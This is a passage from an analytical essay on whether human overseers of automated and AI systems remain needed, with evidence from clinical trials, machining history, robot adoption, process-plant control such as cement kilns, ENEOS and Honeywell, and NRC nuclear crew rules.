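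Other early research had similar results. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams often did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams were more likely to outperform both when the person was better than the AI to begin with, and each improvement in the model makes that condition harder for overseers to meet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials with clinicians and found that a clinician with AI did not consistently beat AI alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

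Oversight depends more on how overseers act when the model is wrong than on their average score. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in its advice. Amoei and colleagues report that the bad advice lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

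Experience only partly protects overseers from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even readers who could evidently classify most mammograms correctly by themselves often followed the wrong suggestions.

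Doctors don't always defer to AI in practice. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with the notes of other doctors. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot. It is less clear whether they were exercising independent judgment or just ignoring it.

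People appear to contribute more when the task involves more than approving an answer. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, ran a ten-day data science competition in which 29 teams could use any AI tools they liked. The best AI system working alone would have placed ninth. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. The top teams' results support that, since they beat the system, but many other teams did worse than it did. The system scored 0.510 with a limit of ten minutes per problem, while the median team scored 0.156, partly because teams got zero for problems they skipped. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test.

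Jain and colleagues raised accuracy by limiting both what people checked and what they saw. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% when people checked only the 280 doubtful sentences, and to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm.

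None of the models in these trials learned mainly from the people checking them. The checkers' errors probably overlapped less with the model's than an operator's would with those of a model trained on that operator, so the results may overstate how useful overseers would be once a model has learned their tacit knowledge.

### Attention to a system that is usually right

Checking an AI system's work takes effort, and overseers have less reason to make that effort when the system is better. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely too much on AI are often reasonably weighing the effort of checking against the likely benefit.

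An invented example shows how this could make a weaker AI the better choice. Suppose a careful check catches 80% of errors, takes effort the overseer values at $2, and earns the overseer $50 in bonus or reputation for each error caught. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check earns 0.10 × 0.80 × $50 = $4 on average, so the overseer checks and misses errors in only 2% of cases. If a better system is wrong 3% of the time, a check earns $1.20 on average, so the overseer approves everything unread and the full 3% get through.

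| | Weaker system | Better system | Much better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 decisions | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Does the overseer check? | Yes | No | No |
| Errors caught | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| **Errors left** | **200** | **300** | **100** |

With these figures, overseers stop checking once the system's error rate falls below 5%. A system that is wrong between 2% and 5% of the time therefore leaves more errors than the weaker system does with an attentive overseer. Below 2%, the better system leaves fewer errors even if nobody is checking, and the overseer no longer serves a purpose.

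An employer in the middle range can use the better system and make checking worthwhile again by paying the overseer more than about $83 for each error caught. Only 60 errors would then remain. The employer could instead plant about 250 known errors among the 10,000 decisions and pay for catching those too, so that the overseer again expects more than 5% of decisions to be wrong. Both remedies work only if someone can tell when the overseer has caught a real error, which is often hard in a control room.

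Jain and colleagues also mention studies in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Deciding first would also protect the independence of their errors. But an overseer who decides every case from scratch does the whole job, so the employer saves none of the labour the system was supposed to replace.

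## Factories: inspectors, machinists and supervisors

Trials that show whether an overseer improves results don't show what the employer then does with the job. Manufacturers have been making that decision for decades. By the late 1940s engineers could record a machine's movements while a skilled worker operated it and have the machine repeat them. Manufacturers have since automated much of the cutting, welding and measuring that people used to do or supervise.

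### Recording a machinist

Machinists shape metal parts on lathes and milling machines, working from a drawing and guiding the cutting tool by hand. In 1947, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback, a system that stored those movements on magnetic tape. Noble (2011) explains in *Forces of Production* that a machinist made the first part as usual while the tape recorded the machine's movements. On playback, motors repeated them to within a thousandth of an inch.

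Lawrence Peaslee, one of the engineers, pointed out that the tape also held adjustments machinists make without thinking, such as those that compensate for wear. The tape therefore recorded tacit knowledge. But unlike a behavioural clone, a tape can only replay what was recorded, even if the next piece of metal is harder.

Suppose a workshop makes 50 copies each of 200 different parts a year, and every copy takes an hour. Making them all by hand takes 10,000 hours of skilled work. With record-playback, a machinist spends 200 hours making the first copies, and less skilled people load and unload the machine for the rest. A GE manager called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Most machinists in such a workshop would have lost their jobs, but the company would still have needed one for next year's 200 new parts.

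GE's engineers did all the machining for the demonstrations themselves and did not tell the union about the project, so nobody learned whether machinists would have cooperated.

### Why a rival method won

Numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with Air Force money, did away with the recording. A programmer worked from the drawing and wrote every movement as numbers, which a tape fed to the machine. This was slow and expensive, but it could in principle produce shapes that no machinist could cut by hand.

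Record-playback's motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback, and the equipment shown at demonstrations was obviously unfinished. GE also offered it only to machine-tool builders, although small workshops might have been keener customers. GE stopped promoting it after 1949, once it had accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

Noble puts most weight on another reason, managers' wish to depend less on machinists. A 1946 strike had closed every GE plant in the country and ended with the company granting a large pay rise. Record-playback needed a skilled worker for each new tape. Earl Troup, who worked at GE, recalled that under that system "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", and that numerical control moved it to management.

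These are memories from decades later, and Noble wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement. Still, the technical case for numerical control was weak outside the aircraft industry, since by Noble's estimate machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. Managers' wish for control probably mattered, though the evidence can't show how much compared with an unfinished product and a very large customer.

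Manufacturers could capture machinists' tacit knowledge with record-playback, but they mostly turned it down, partly because they would still have needed machinists. They then replaced many machinists using a method that didn't require the recordings. This history fits poorly with the argument that overseers lose their jobs because employers capture what they know. Record-playback did catch on in industrial robots, where Noble says it was the dominant method for many years.

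### What machinists were still needed for

Enthusiasts expected numerical control to need hardly any skill on the shop floor. MIT's engineers reportedly preferred law students to trained machinists as operators because the students would follow the instructions and leave the machine alone.

In real factories, new programs contained mistakes that appeared only when the machine ran, castings arrived with flaws, and tools wore out. A machinist at Boeing said that operators frequently had to override the programmed cutting speed to get good parts. Noble also describes a supervisor at the manufacturer Hamilton Standard who did not want operators changing programs but expected them to know what to do in an emergency.

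Factories nonetheless cut labour sharply. Hamilton Standard halved its shop-floor workforce between 1969 and 1979 while output rose every year. Numerical control allowed Cincinnati Milacron, a machine-tool maker, to cut direct labour by 20% to 25%. Neither figure is compared with similar factories that kept their old machines, so other changes may account for part of the reductions.

Employers also disagreed about what kind of operator the machines needed. Several put operators of the new machines in a lower pay grade. Brown and Sharpe, another toolmaker, paid them at least as much as other machinists, because a small error on such expensive equipment could cost a great deal.

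In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows objected that Noble had overstated the loss of skill. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company, wrote that the big aerospace firms accounted for fewer than 10% of numerical control installations, and that the machines made jobs in small workshops more skilled. As a supplier, he had an interest in this view, but the objection is fair because most of the factories Noble describes belonged to large companies. Employers could use numerical control to separate programming from cutting, but they did not have to.

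### Supervisors at companies that bought robots

Research on Canadian companies gives firmer figures for a different group of overseers, the managers who supervise production workers. Canada makes very few industrial robots, so its customs records show who bought them. Statistics Canada counts 3,085 businesses that imported robots, and over half of them seem to have used the robots in production.

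Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, found that companies that invested in robots employed more people but fewer managers. An earlier version, Dixon (2020), *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, describes the method. The researchers linked customs records to tax data on 168,729 companies from 2000 to 2015 and to a survey of 3,981 workplaces from 2001 to 2006. They followed each company over time and compared robot users with similar companies without robots in the same industry, province and year.

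| When a company doubled its stock of robots | Typical change |
|---|---|
| All employees | 1% more |
| Managers | 5% fewer |
| Workers with trade or vocational training | 2% fewer |
| Workers with a high-school education or less | 1.5% more |
| Workers with a university degree | 1% more |

These percentages are based on the results for matched companies, and the raw numbers are more striking. Between 2001 and 2006, the number of managers fell by 47% at workplaces with robots and by 5% at the others. Each remaining manager supervised more people.

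The proposed explanation is that robots make output steadier, which leaves supervisors with less to check. A small reduction in variation can greatly reduce the number of faults. Suppose a weld needs attention if it is more than 3 millimetres out of place, and welds made by hand scatter around the right spot with a standard deviation of 1.5 millimetres. About 455 in 10,000 will need attention. If a robot reduces the standard deviation to 1 millimetre, only about 27 will. Reducing the scatter by a third would therefore let one supervisor deal with the faults from about 17 times as many welds.

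Dixon did not measure how steady each company's output was, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Companies that invested in robots placed more importance on improving quality, but not on cutting labour costs. That makes it less likely that they bought robots to get rid of managers.

Supervision may also have become easier because the workforce changed. Standardised work is easier to measure, and software can do some of the measuring. In Dixon's example, a system in Amazon's warehouses tracks each worker's output and recommends warnings and dismissals. It does part of a supervisor's job by counting output, without needing to learn how supervisors judge people.

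The remaining managers also lost authority. Decisions about training tended to move down to ordinary employees, while decisions about which production technology to use moved up to owners or headquarters. Only the move up to owners or headquarters fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that control will become more centralised.

A company with a full order book might hire people and buy robots at the same time, in which case the robots did not create the extra jobs. Dixon tried to allow for this by using falling robot prices to predict which companies would invest, since cheaper robots matter most in industries with a lot of dexterous manual work. The rise in total employment still appeared in this test. Dixon did not test the fall in managers this way, but growing orders can't easily explain it, because they would normally lead a company to hire more managers. The results also don't show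 what happened to rivals that lost business to the robot users.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's recent experience looks like the opposite of all this, because the company brought in experienced people after automating. Only some of them were rehires, although press reports described 350 rehired veterans. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford took them on over three years, and that some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Carscoops adds that some came from other carmakers. Ford told the car website Motor1 that it had found more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", according to Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Ford (2026) puts the number at roughly 300. None of these accounts gives the number of rehires.

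The people Ford rehired are engineers, not inspectors, despite the Transport Topics headline *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. They run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs to find parts that might fail, before any factory makes them. They also teach younger engineers and retrain the company's AI tools.

Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly assumed that giving AI the existing design requirements would be enough to produce good quality. Similarly, written instructions improved Bridgewater's models, but not enough. Ford, however, has not given figures for its tools' performance before and after the veterans worked on them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tools learned.

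O'Connor writes in The Straits Times that the veterans came back to train the machines, but leaves out the weekly reviews, where the engineers check designs themselves. Rosenholtz goes further and concludes that Ford brought people back temporarily to train their own replacements. Ford doesn't say that in its statement, which describes the specialists as working alongside newer staff and teaching them.

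Ford's quality has improved since. JD Power (2026) ranked it best among mass-market brands on problems reported by new owners, up from tenth a year earlier, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles. However, the company had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, manufacturing and supply, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Ford attributes its biggest improvement, in infotainment, to better software. The veterans may well have helped, but the ranking doesn't measure how much, and it covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America.

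Dixon mentions a similar retreat at Tesla, which brought workers back after too much automation slowed production of its Model 3. But they returned to build cars, so the case is better evidence of the limits of robots than of the value of oversight.

### Cameras on the assembly line

Ford is automating inspection on its assembly lines. Rogelberg reports that it has more than 1,000 AI cameras in 33 plants, which check details such as whether hoses and electrical connectors are properly attached. When the system finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who fixes it before the vehicle moves on. The system now does the watching and much of the judging, while the operator is still needed to make the repair by hand.

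Engineers can train a camera system of this kind on photographs of connectors they know to be loose or tight, without using inspectors' decisions. Ford has not explained how it trained its system.

It is also unclear whether anyone has lost a job because of the cameras. In *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*, LaReau (2025) puts the workforce of Ford's Dearborn Truck Plant at 3,600, but that total doesn't separate inspectors from other workers. In *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that more than 10,000 of the company's 56,000 unionised workers are in skilled trades, and that their work is shifting from conveyors to robots and other automated equipment. To find out whether AI inspection replaces inspectors, a researcher would need the number of inspectors per thousand vehicles at the same plant before and after the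 cameras arrived.

### How many inspectors are left

The United States had about 598,000 quality control inspectors in 2024, 63% of them in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*. Their median pay was $47,460 a year, slightly below the $49,500 median for all workers. The bureau expected almost no change in their number by 2034, with about 69,900 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

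The Bureau of Labor Statistics once forecast that the number of inspectors would fall from 520,700 in 2016 to 465,200 by 2026. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Quality Control Inspectors*, which reproduces the official text, attributes the expected fall to automated inspection equipment. Instead, the number had risen by about 15% by 2024, although the 2016 and 2024 counts may not be strictly comparable.

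This is good evidence against the idea that automated inspection was about to eliminate the occupation, but much weaker evidence that each inspector is as necessary as before. Suppose a factory with ten inspectors raises its output by 60%, and new scanners let each inspector cover 40% more parts. The factory now needs between 11 and 12 inspectors, so employment has risen, but without the scanners it would have needed 16.

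The bureau expects scanners to further reduce measurement time, but expects people to keep testing products for taste, texture and performance. Where automated systems do the inspecting, some inspectors now check the equipment, review its output and examine a random sample of products.

### Which changes came from captured knowledge

| Workers | What happened to their posts | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
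| Machinists under numerical control | Spread, with many removed | Programs written from drawings |
| Managers at Canadian robot users | Spread | Steadier output and easier measurement |
| Ford's specialist engineers | Kept and added to, probably improving results | AI tools that lacked their experience |
| Ford's assembly-line operators | Kept, at least to make corrections | Cameras that can't fix what they find |
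| US quality inspectors | Kept overall, possibly spread | Demand for inspection, partly offset by automation |

None of these posts is clearly vestigial, because nobody has compared results with and without the people who fill them.

The job losses in the table came mainly from ordinary automation. Numerical control and robots changed how factories made things, which left less work for the people who had guided or watched the old process. Employers didn't need a record of those people's judgment to make this change. Premise 1, that employers pay overseers for judgment the machine lacks, was true of many of these workers, but a steadier process can reduce the need for that judgment without reproducing it.

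Demand and trade make the national figures hard to interpret. If a company moves a production line abroad, inspectors at home lose their jobs even though the inspection work hasn't changed, and the jobs return if the line does. The growth in inspectors since 2016 shows only that more jobs were added than lost, whatever the causes.

Of the companies discussed here, only Ford is deliberately using experts to improve the AI tools they work with. If it later cuts the number of specialists and its new designs stay as reliable, that would be evidence for the Codifier's Curse. But Ford keeps designing new vehicles, which can fail in ways its older ones did not. It might therefore keep needing its engineers, just as the record-playback workshop needed its machinist again for each new part.

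## Process plants: who is left in the control room

Operators of refineries, chemical works and power stations can rarely stop the process to deal with a fault, the way car makers can stop an assembly line while someone refits a hose. The process keeps heating, reacting or filling while they work out what is wrong, and shutting it down carries its own risks.

### What the operator does

Most second-by-second control in a process plant has been automatic for decades. A standard controller, called a PID controller, moves a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Operators choose the targets, settle conflicts between them and take over when a controller can't handle a situation. A separate safety system shuts equipment down if a reading passes a hard limit.

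Operators have more to do when a plant is starting up. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, describes them switching equipment on and off, bringing flows to the point where automatic control can take over, and correcting foreseeable faults such as a sticking valve. In Jantzen's example, an experimental distillation column, the most critical decisions are about timing, such as when to start a heat pump and when to turn off the outside heat supply.

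Vimal Kapur, the chief executive of Honeywell Technologies, told a conference in November 2026 that refineries, hospitals and data centres run themselves "maybe 95%", with a person handling the exceptions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, reports that Kapur also thinks these systems are now too complex for people to keep up with. The 95% figure is a conference remark rather than a measurement, and his company sells the software that is supposed to help. But if he is right, operators are struggling to handle the exceptions, which is the work employers still need them for.

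A plant's average performance is a poor guide to whether it needs operators. Suppose new software saves $2 million a year in normal operation but handles rare upsets badly, raising the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The expected loss from accidents rises by $4 million a year, twice the saving. Yet the software would probably look like a success for the first four years, because the plant has a 98% chance of getting through them without an accident.

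### Cement kilns that ran on operators' rules

Cement makers have been handing operators' work to software since about 1980. A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Limestone, clay and sand take three to four hours to travel down it towards a flame and come out as clinker, the lumps that mills grind into cement. Engineers began trying to control kilns with mathematical models in the mid-1960s, but *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990), a patent belonging to the Danish equipment maker F. L. Smidth, describes the results as disappointing.

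In the 1970s two of the company's engineers, L. P. Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard, tried using operators' own rules instead. Jantzen traces the idea to an earlier experiment in controlling a steam engine by rules, and to a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. One of the textbook's rules applies when the kiln's burning zone is at the right temperature but oxygen is low and the back end is too cool. The operator should speed up the fan and then add fuel, because the fan supplies the oxygen the extra fuel will need.

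Words such as "low" have no sharp boundary. The engineers chose fuzzy logic, which handles this by letting a reading be low to any degree between 0 and 1. The patent gives the example of a simplified controller with three rules: cut the coal if oxygen is low, leave the coal unchanged if oxygen is about right, and add coal if oxygen is high. A reading of 1.21%, where 1.6% is normal, counts as low to degree 0.42, about right to degree 0.99 and high to degree 0. The better a rule's condition fits the reading, the more that rule affects the result, and here the controller cuts the coal by 0.105 tonnes an hour. With a sharp cut-off at 1.2%, it would have done nothing at 1.21% and made a much larger cut at 1.19%.

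Operators also have to trade goals against one another, such as steady running and low fuel use. Jantzen describes a later version of the system that ranks the goals and measures how far the kiln is from meeting each one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the actions for lower-ranked goals by

weight = 1 − distance from the higher-ranked goal

If stability ranks above fuel savings and is off by 0.8, adjustments to save fuel shrink to a fifth of their usual size. An experienced operator would probably also stop trying to save fuel if the kiln were unstable.

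F. L. Smidth began selling the system in 1980. By the time of the patent, the company could usually keep a kiln under automatic control for 85% to 90% of the time, which left people in charge for an average of 2.4 to 3.6 hours a day. Those hours included start-up, which the patent describes as a time of considerable risk of damage, when the kiln needs a lot of attention. Operators started the kiln by hand, and the controller usually took over once production had reached 70% to 100% of its normal level.

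The patent's purpose was to automate much of the start-up as well. In a trial on a kiln that could make 3,000 tonnes a day, the new rules let the controller take over at 30% to 35% of normal load. The operator still had to preheat the kiln, which took up to 30 hours after a long stop. The work left to people shrank as engineers wrote more rules, so it was not a fixed set of tasks that only people could do.

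None of these figures shows how many operators a plant needs. A kiln that runs itself 90% of the time may still need someone on every shift, because faults can happen at any time. Jantzen also leaves the operator to decide whether manual or automatic control will work better at a given moment, and warns that this may create conflicts. When all three readings are fine, the textbook prescribes no action but adds "do not get overconfident, and keep all conditions under close observation". That is another reason to keep someone in the control room, because a controller can observe only the conditions it has sensors for.

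The kiln controllers also captured very little tacit knowledge, since much of their content was already in a textbook. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance* describes five advice programs built from that textbook's rules and from observation of operators at work. The test compared the programs' advice with a log of the operators' actions to find out which program imitated them best, but it did not measure how well the kiln ran.

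### A distillation column that learned in a simulator

The best-documented recent case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the tower steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Conventional controllers could not do both, so operators adjusted a pair of valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* adds that the results varied with the operator's expertise.

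Yokogawa's engineers used plant data to build a simulator of the column, and a program practised on it by reinforcement learning, trying actions, receiving a score for the results, and gradually shifting towards actions that scored higher. The program did not learn by imitating the operators' valve movements, although the plant seems an ideal place to record the best operators and train a model to copy them. People still supplied knowledge, because somebody had to decide what the score should reward, and the plant's staff helped to evaluate and refine the program.

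For the next six months, the program only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The program then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes a member of the plant's staff who got several phone calls during those weeks from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now say they pick up new know-how by watching it.

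Yokogawa (2023) reports that operators no longer needed to adjust the valves by hand, and that the program held the level in this column with 40% less steam than manual control had used. ENEOS says the program has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

That is a good record for routine control but limited evidence about rare failures. Four years without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one every 16 months. Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the program handles change. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after that shutdown. If engineers had to revise the model, its performance afterwards is weaker evidence that it can adapt by itself.

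ENEOS does not rely on the program to keep the plant safe. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the old alarms and automatic shutdowns still work, and operators can switch it off. The operators therefore still oversee the column, but they no longer make the frequent adjustments. The plant's staff think steadier control of the level would lighten the operators' work further.

Yokogawa has since installed several such programs at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again training them on a simulator. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the plant initially used about 5% less power and 10% to 15% less of both steam and amine, the chemical that removes acid gases. Operators also intervened much less often, but the article gives no figure for this.

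### Honeywell's forecasts and ABB's operator logs

Honeywell's Experion Cognition, demonstrated at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, is more ambitious because it is meant to handle abnormal situations and not just a difficult routine task. The evidence for it is thinner. In January 2026 Borouge announced that a trial in live production showed the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). These figures are estimates of what the software might do, not results it had achieved.

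Honeywell's June announcement gives only one performance figure, which is that the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead across several pilots. It is hard to know how useful this lead time is without the number of missed incidents and false warnings, since software that warned constantly would also warn before every incident.

Honeywell's statements about operators are not quite consistent. In its June announcement the company promised "autonomous control rooms", but Kapur said in April that it would probably build systems that were "more augmented and less autonomous", and in November that the aim was not to replace jobs. He also said that the main obstacle is data, because a plant's data sits in its own systems and making it usable takes people with deep knowledge of the field. Catalini and colleagues would call this proprietary knowledge. Honeywell's customers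 need experienced people to help build software that Honeywell hopes less experienced people will be able to use.

Of these suppliers, ABB comes closest to capturing operators' knowledge in the way described in the argument against overseers. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, mostly ABB researchers, describe a set of tools called the Augmented Operator, which the company developed with the Norwegian oil producer OKEA. One tool analyses the log of every action operators have taken at a plant, such as opening valves, changing targets and overriding systems. It looks for sequences that recur in similar situations and turns them into model procedures for handling an alarm or starting a piece of equipment.

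The log also shows how long operators waited between steps, which could be valuable because, as Jantzen points out, written procedures tend to be vague about timing. But a sequence can recur because it works or because the whole crew learned the same bad habit, so the software offers the procedure to an operator, who can test it on a model of the plant before using it. An ordinary simulator runs only 5 to 10 times faster than the real process, so an operator would need 6 to 12 minutes to see the effects of a change that takes an hour to settle. ABB trained a faster model to make such tests practical.

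ABB tested that faster model with data from OKEA's Draugen oil platform, where it predicted ten minutes ahead how changing a pump's speed would affect signals that can shut equipment down. Another tool searched old records for incidents like the current one and helped trace repeated pump failures to low suction pressure. Tan and colleagues call the tests successful but give no error rates, and they don't compare operators who had the tools with those who didn't.

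| System | What the company measured | What it promises or hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa at ENEOS | 40% less steam for one column, no manual valve adjustments | The same approach in harder processes |
| Yokogawa at Fadhili | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, fewer interventions | Results still under detailed evaluation |
| Honeywell at Borouge and other sites | Warnings 5–10 minutes before alarm incidents | Up to 20% more efficiency, a wider job for each operator |
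| ABB at Draugen | Working forecasts and searches of past incidents, without error rates | Better decisions by novices and experts |

No company in the table has published the number of operators per shift before and after. Even so, the comparison does not fit well with the argument about captured judgment, because Yokogawa's program took over a task completely without copying operators' actions, while ABB's tools learn from those actions and leave the decisions to operators.

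### From less work to fewer operators

Saving operators' time does not automatically lower a plant's wage bill. At Yokkaichi, an adjustment every 15 minutes comes to 96 a day. If each took two minutes, the program freed a little over three hours in every 24, or about 13% of one round-the-clock post. The plant can't cut 13% of an operator from a shift, so to save money on staff, it would have to spread the remaining operators across more equipment.

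The incentive to spread operators more thinly is strong, because filling one post day and night takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person might work 1,800 of them. Whether spreading them is safe depends less on average workload than on how often several things go wrong at once.

Suppose each of three units runs itself except during upsets, which take up 1% of its time and require one operator's full attention. If the upsets are independent, two or more units will need full attention at once for fewer than three hours a year, and a single operator might manage with someone on call. If every upset instead comes from a steam supply that the units share, the average workload is the same, but the plant will need three operators at once for about 88 hours a year.

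Refinery units feed one another and often share steam, power and cooling water, so their upsets are likely to coincide. An employer that wants to give each operator a second unit should therefore test the plan on a failure that hits both units, rather than rely on months of normal operation. As the automation improves, operators take over less often and get less practice, so such a test becomes harder for them.

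### When the diagnosis is wrong

In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve gives an example of a person failing to catch an AI tool's mistake. The tool recommended replacing a thermocouple, which measures temperature, when the real fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still sticking, and a furnace caught fire.

Neve's story is only an anecdote, since he doesn't identify the plant, the date or the source, but the mistake is easy to understand. A strange temperature reading can mean that the sensor is wrong or that the furnace is getting the wrong amount of fuel, and the reading alone may not show which. Comparing it with a second sensor, or sending someone to watch the valve move, could have shown where the fault was. Neve's explanation is that a "lazy engineer" may take a recommendation at face value. The experiment with radiologists suggests that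 laziness isn't the only cause, since even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

An AI tool might instead catch mistakes that people miss. Neve thinks one could have prevented the March 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers after a distillation tower overfilled with hydrocarbons. Neve suggests software could have compared readings from the level indicators with the amount of liquid that must have been in the tower.

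If 100 cubic metres of liquid flow into a tower every hour and none leaves, the tower holds 300 cubic metres more after three hours. If the level indicator has barely moved, either the indicator or a flow meter is wrong. Software can make this comparison continuously without learning anything from operators.

But Neve's claim that this would have prevented the disaster is too strong. A warning helps only if someone believes it and acts in time, or if the software is authorized to stop the flow. The water utility in Karl's story also had an alarm, but no one was watching the screen.

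Neve also argues that AI, which works with probabilities, should not be used in automatic shutdown systems or basic control loops. The Yokkaichi column is a counterexample for control, because a learned program has directed its valves for years. It doesn't contradict Neve on shutdowns, because ENEOS kept the old safety systems so that it would not have to trust the program to handle them.

### Nuclear power: a minimum crew by law

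A nuclear plant's owner can't reduce the control-room crew just because the software has improved, because US law sets a minimum number of qualified people on duty. In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued interim criteria that required a senior operator in the control room at all times unless the reactor was in cold shutdown. Each site therefore needed at least two senior operators on duty, so that one could stay in the control room while the shift supervisor walked around the plant. In 1983, a permanent NRC rule set minimum numbers of operators and senior operators for every shift.

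Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees. Even if a model matched them, the rule would still require the owner to employ them. Premise 5, that employers cut the post once a model can do the job, is therefore false for these operators as long as the rule is in force.

Fixed crew sizes suit large reactors better than small ones. If the same crew runs a reactor with a twentieth of the output, its wages cost 20 times as much per unit of electricity. The NRC expected requests for exemptions, and *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) set out how its staff should judge them. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the staffing approaches the NRC had been considering for small reactors, or for several reactors at one site, would have required exemptions under the older licensing rules.

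A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC. Companies can choose to license a new plant under it. Instead of following a number that the regulator has fixed, the applicant proposes its own minimum crew, as NRC guidance explains, and has to justify it. What the company must show depends on whether the plant's safety relies on people:

- **Plants that need human action to stay safe.** The company must show, with analysis of how people work with the equipment, that its proposed crew can maintain the plant's safety functions.
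- **Plants that do not.** Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes these as designs that meet the safety criteria without relying on human action. Their operators can work under a general licence, with less need for licensing specific to the site, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains.

Nuclear plants that can stay safe without human action still need operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. They must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are stationed. Every plant's staffing plan must also explain how operators can reach someone with engineering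 expertise in situations that their procedures and training don't cover.

Once the NRC approves a staffing plan, federal regulations require the company to maintain the crew described in it. Part 53 therefore replaces a national minimum with one for each plant. Evidence about what operators contribute also matters more under Part 53, because a company that can show a smaller crew is enough can employ fewer people from the start.

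Operators whom the law requires at a plant that stays safe without them come closer than anyone else in this industry to having a vestigial role. They might still prevent expensive shutdowns or notice a fault that the designers missed. If their role is vestigial, the reason is the reactor's design rather than AI having learned their tacit knowledge.

Existing plants may get more freedom too. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would cover both existing and new plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the changes. Public comments were due by 9 November, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes*. More flexible licensing could make operators easier to recruit or move between plants, but it would not by itself reduce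 the number required on each shift.

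## Clinics: which human checks remain

Many breast screening programmes require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, and a panel may settle their disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. Clinical decision support could clearly help with this work.

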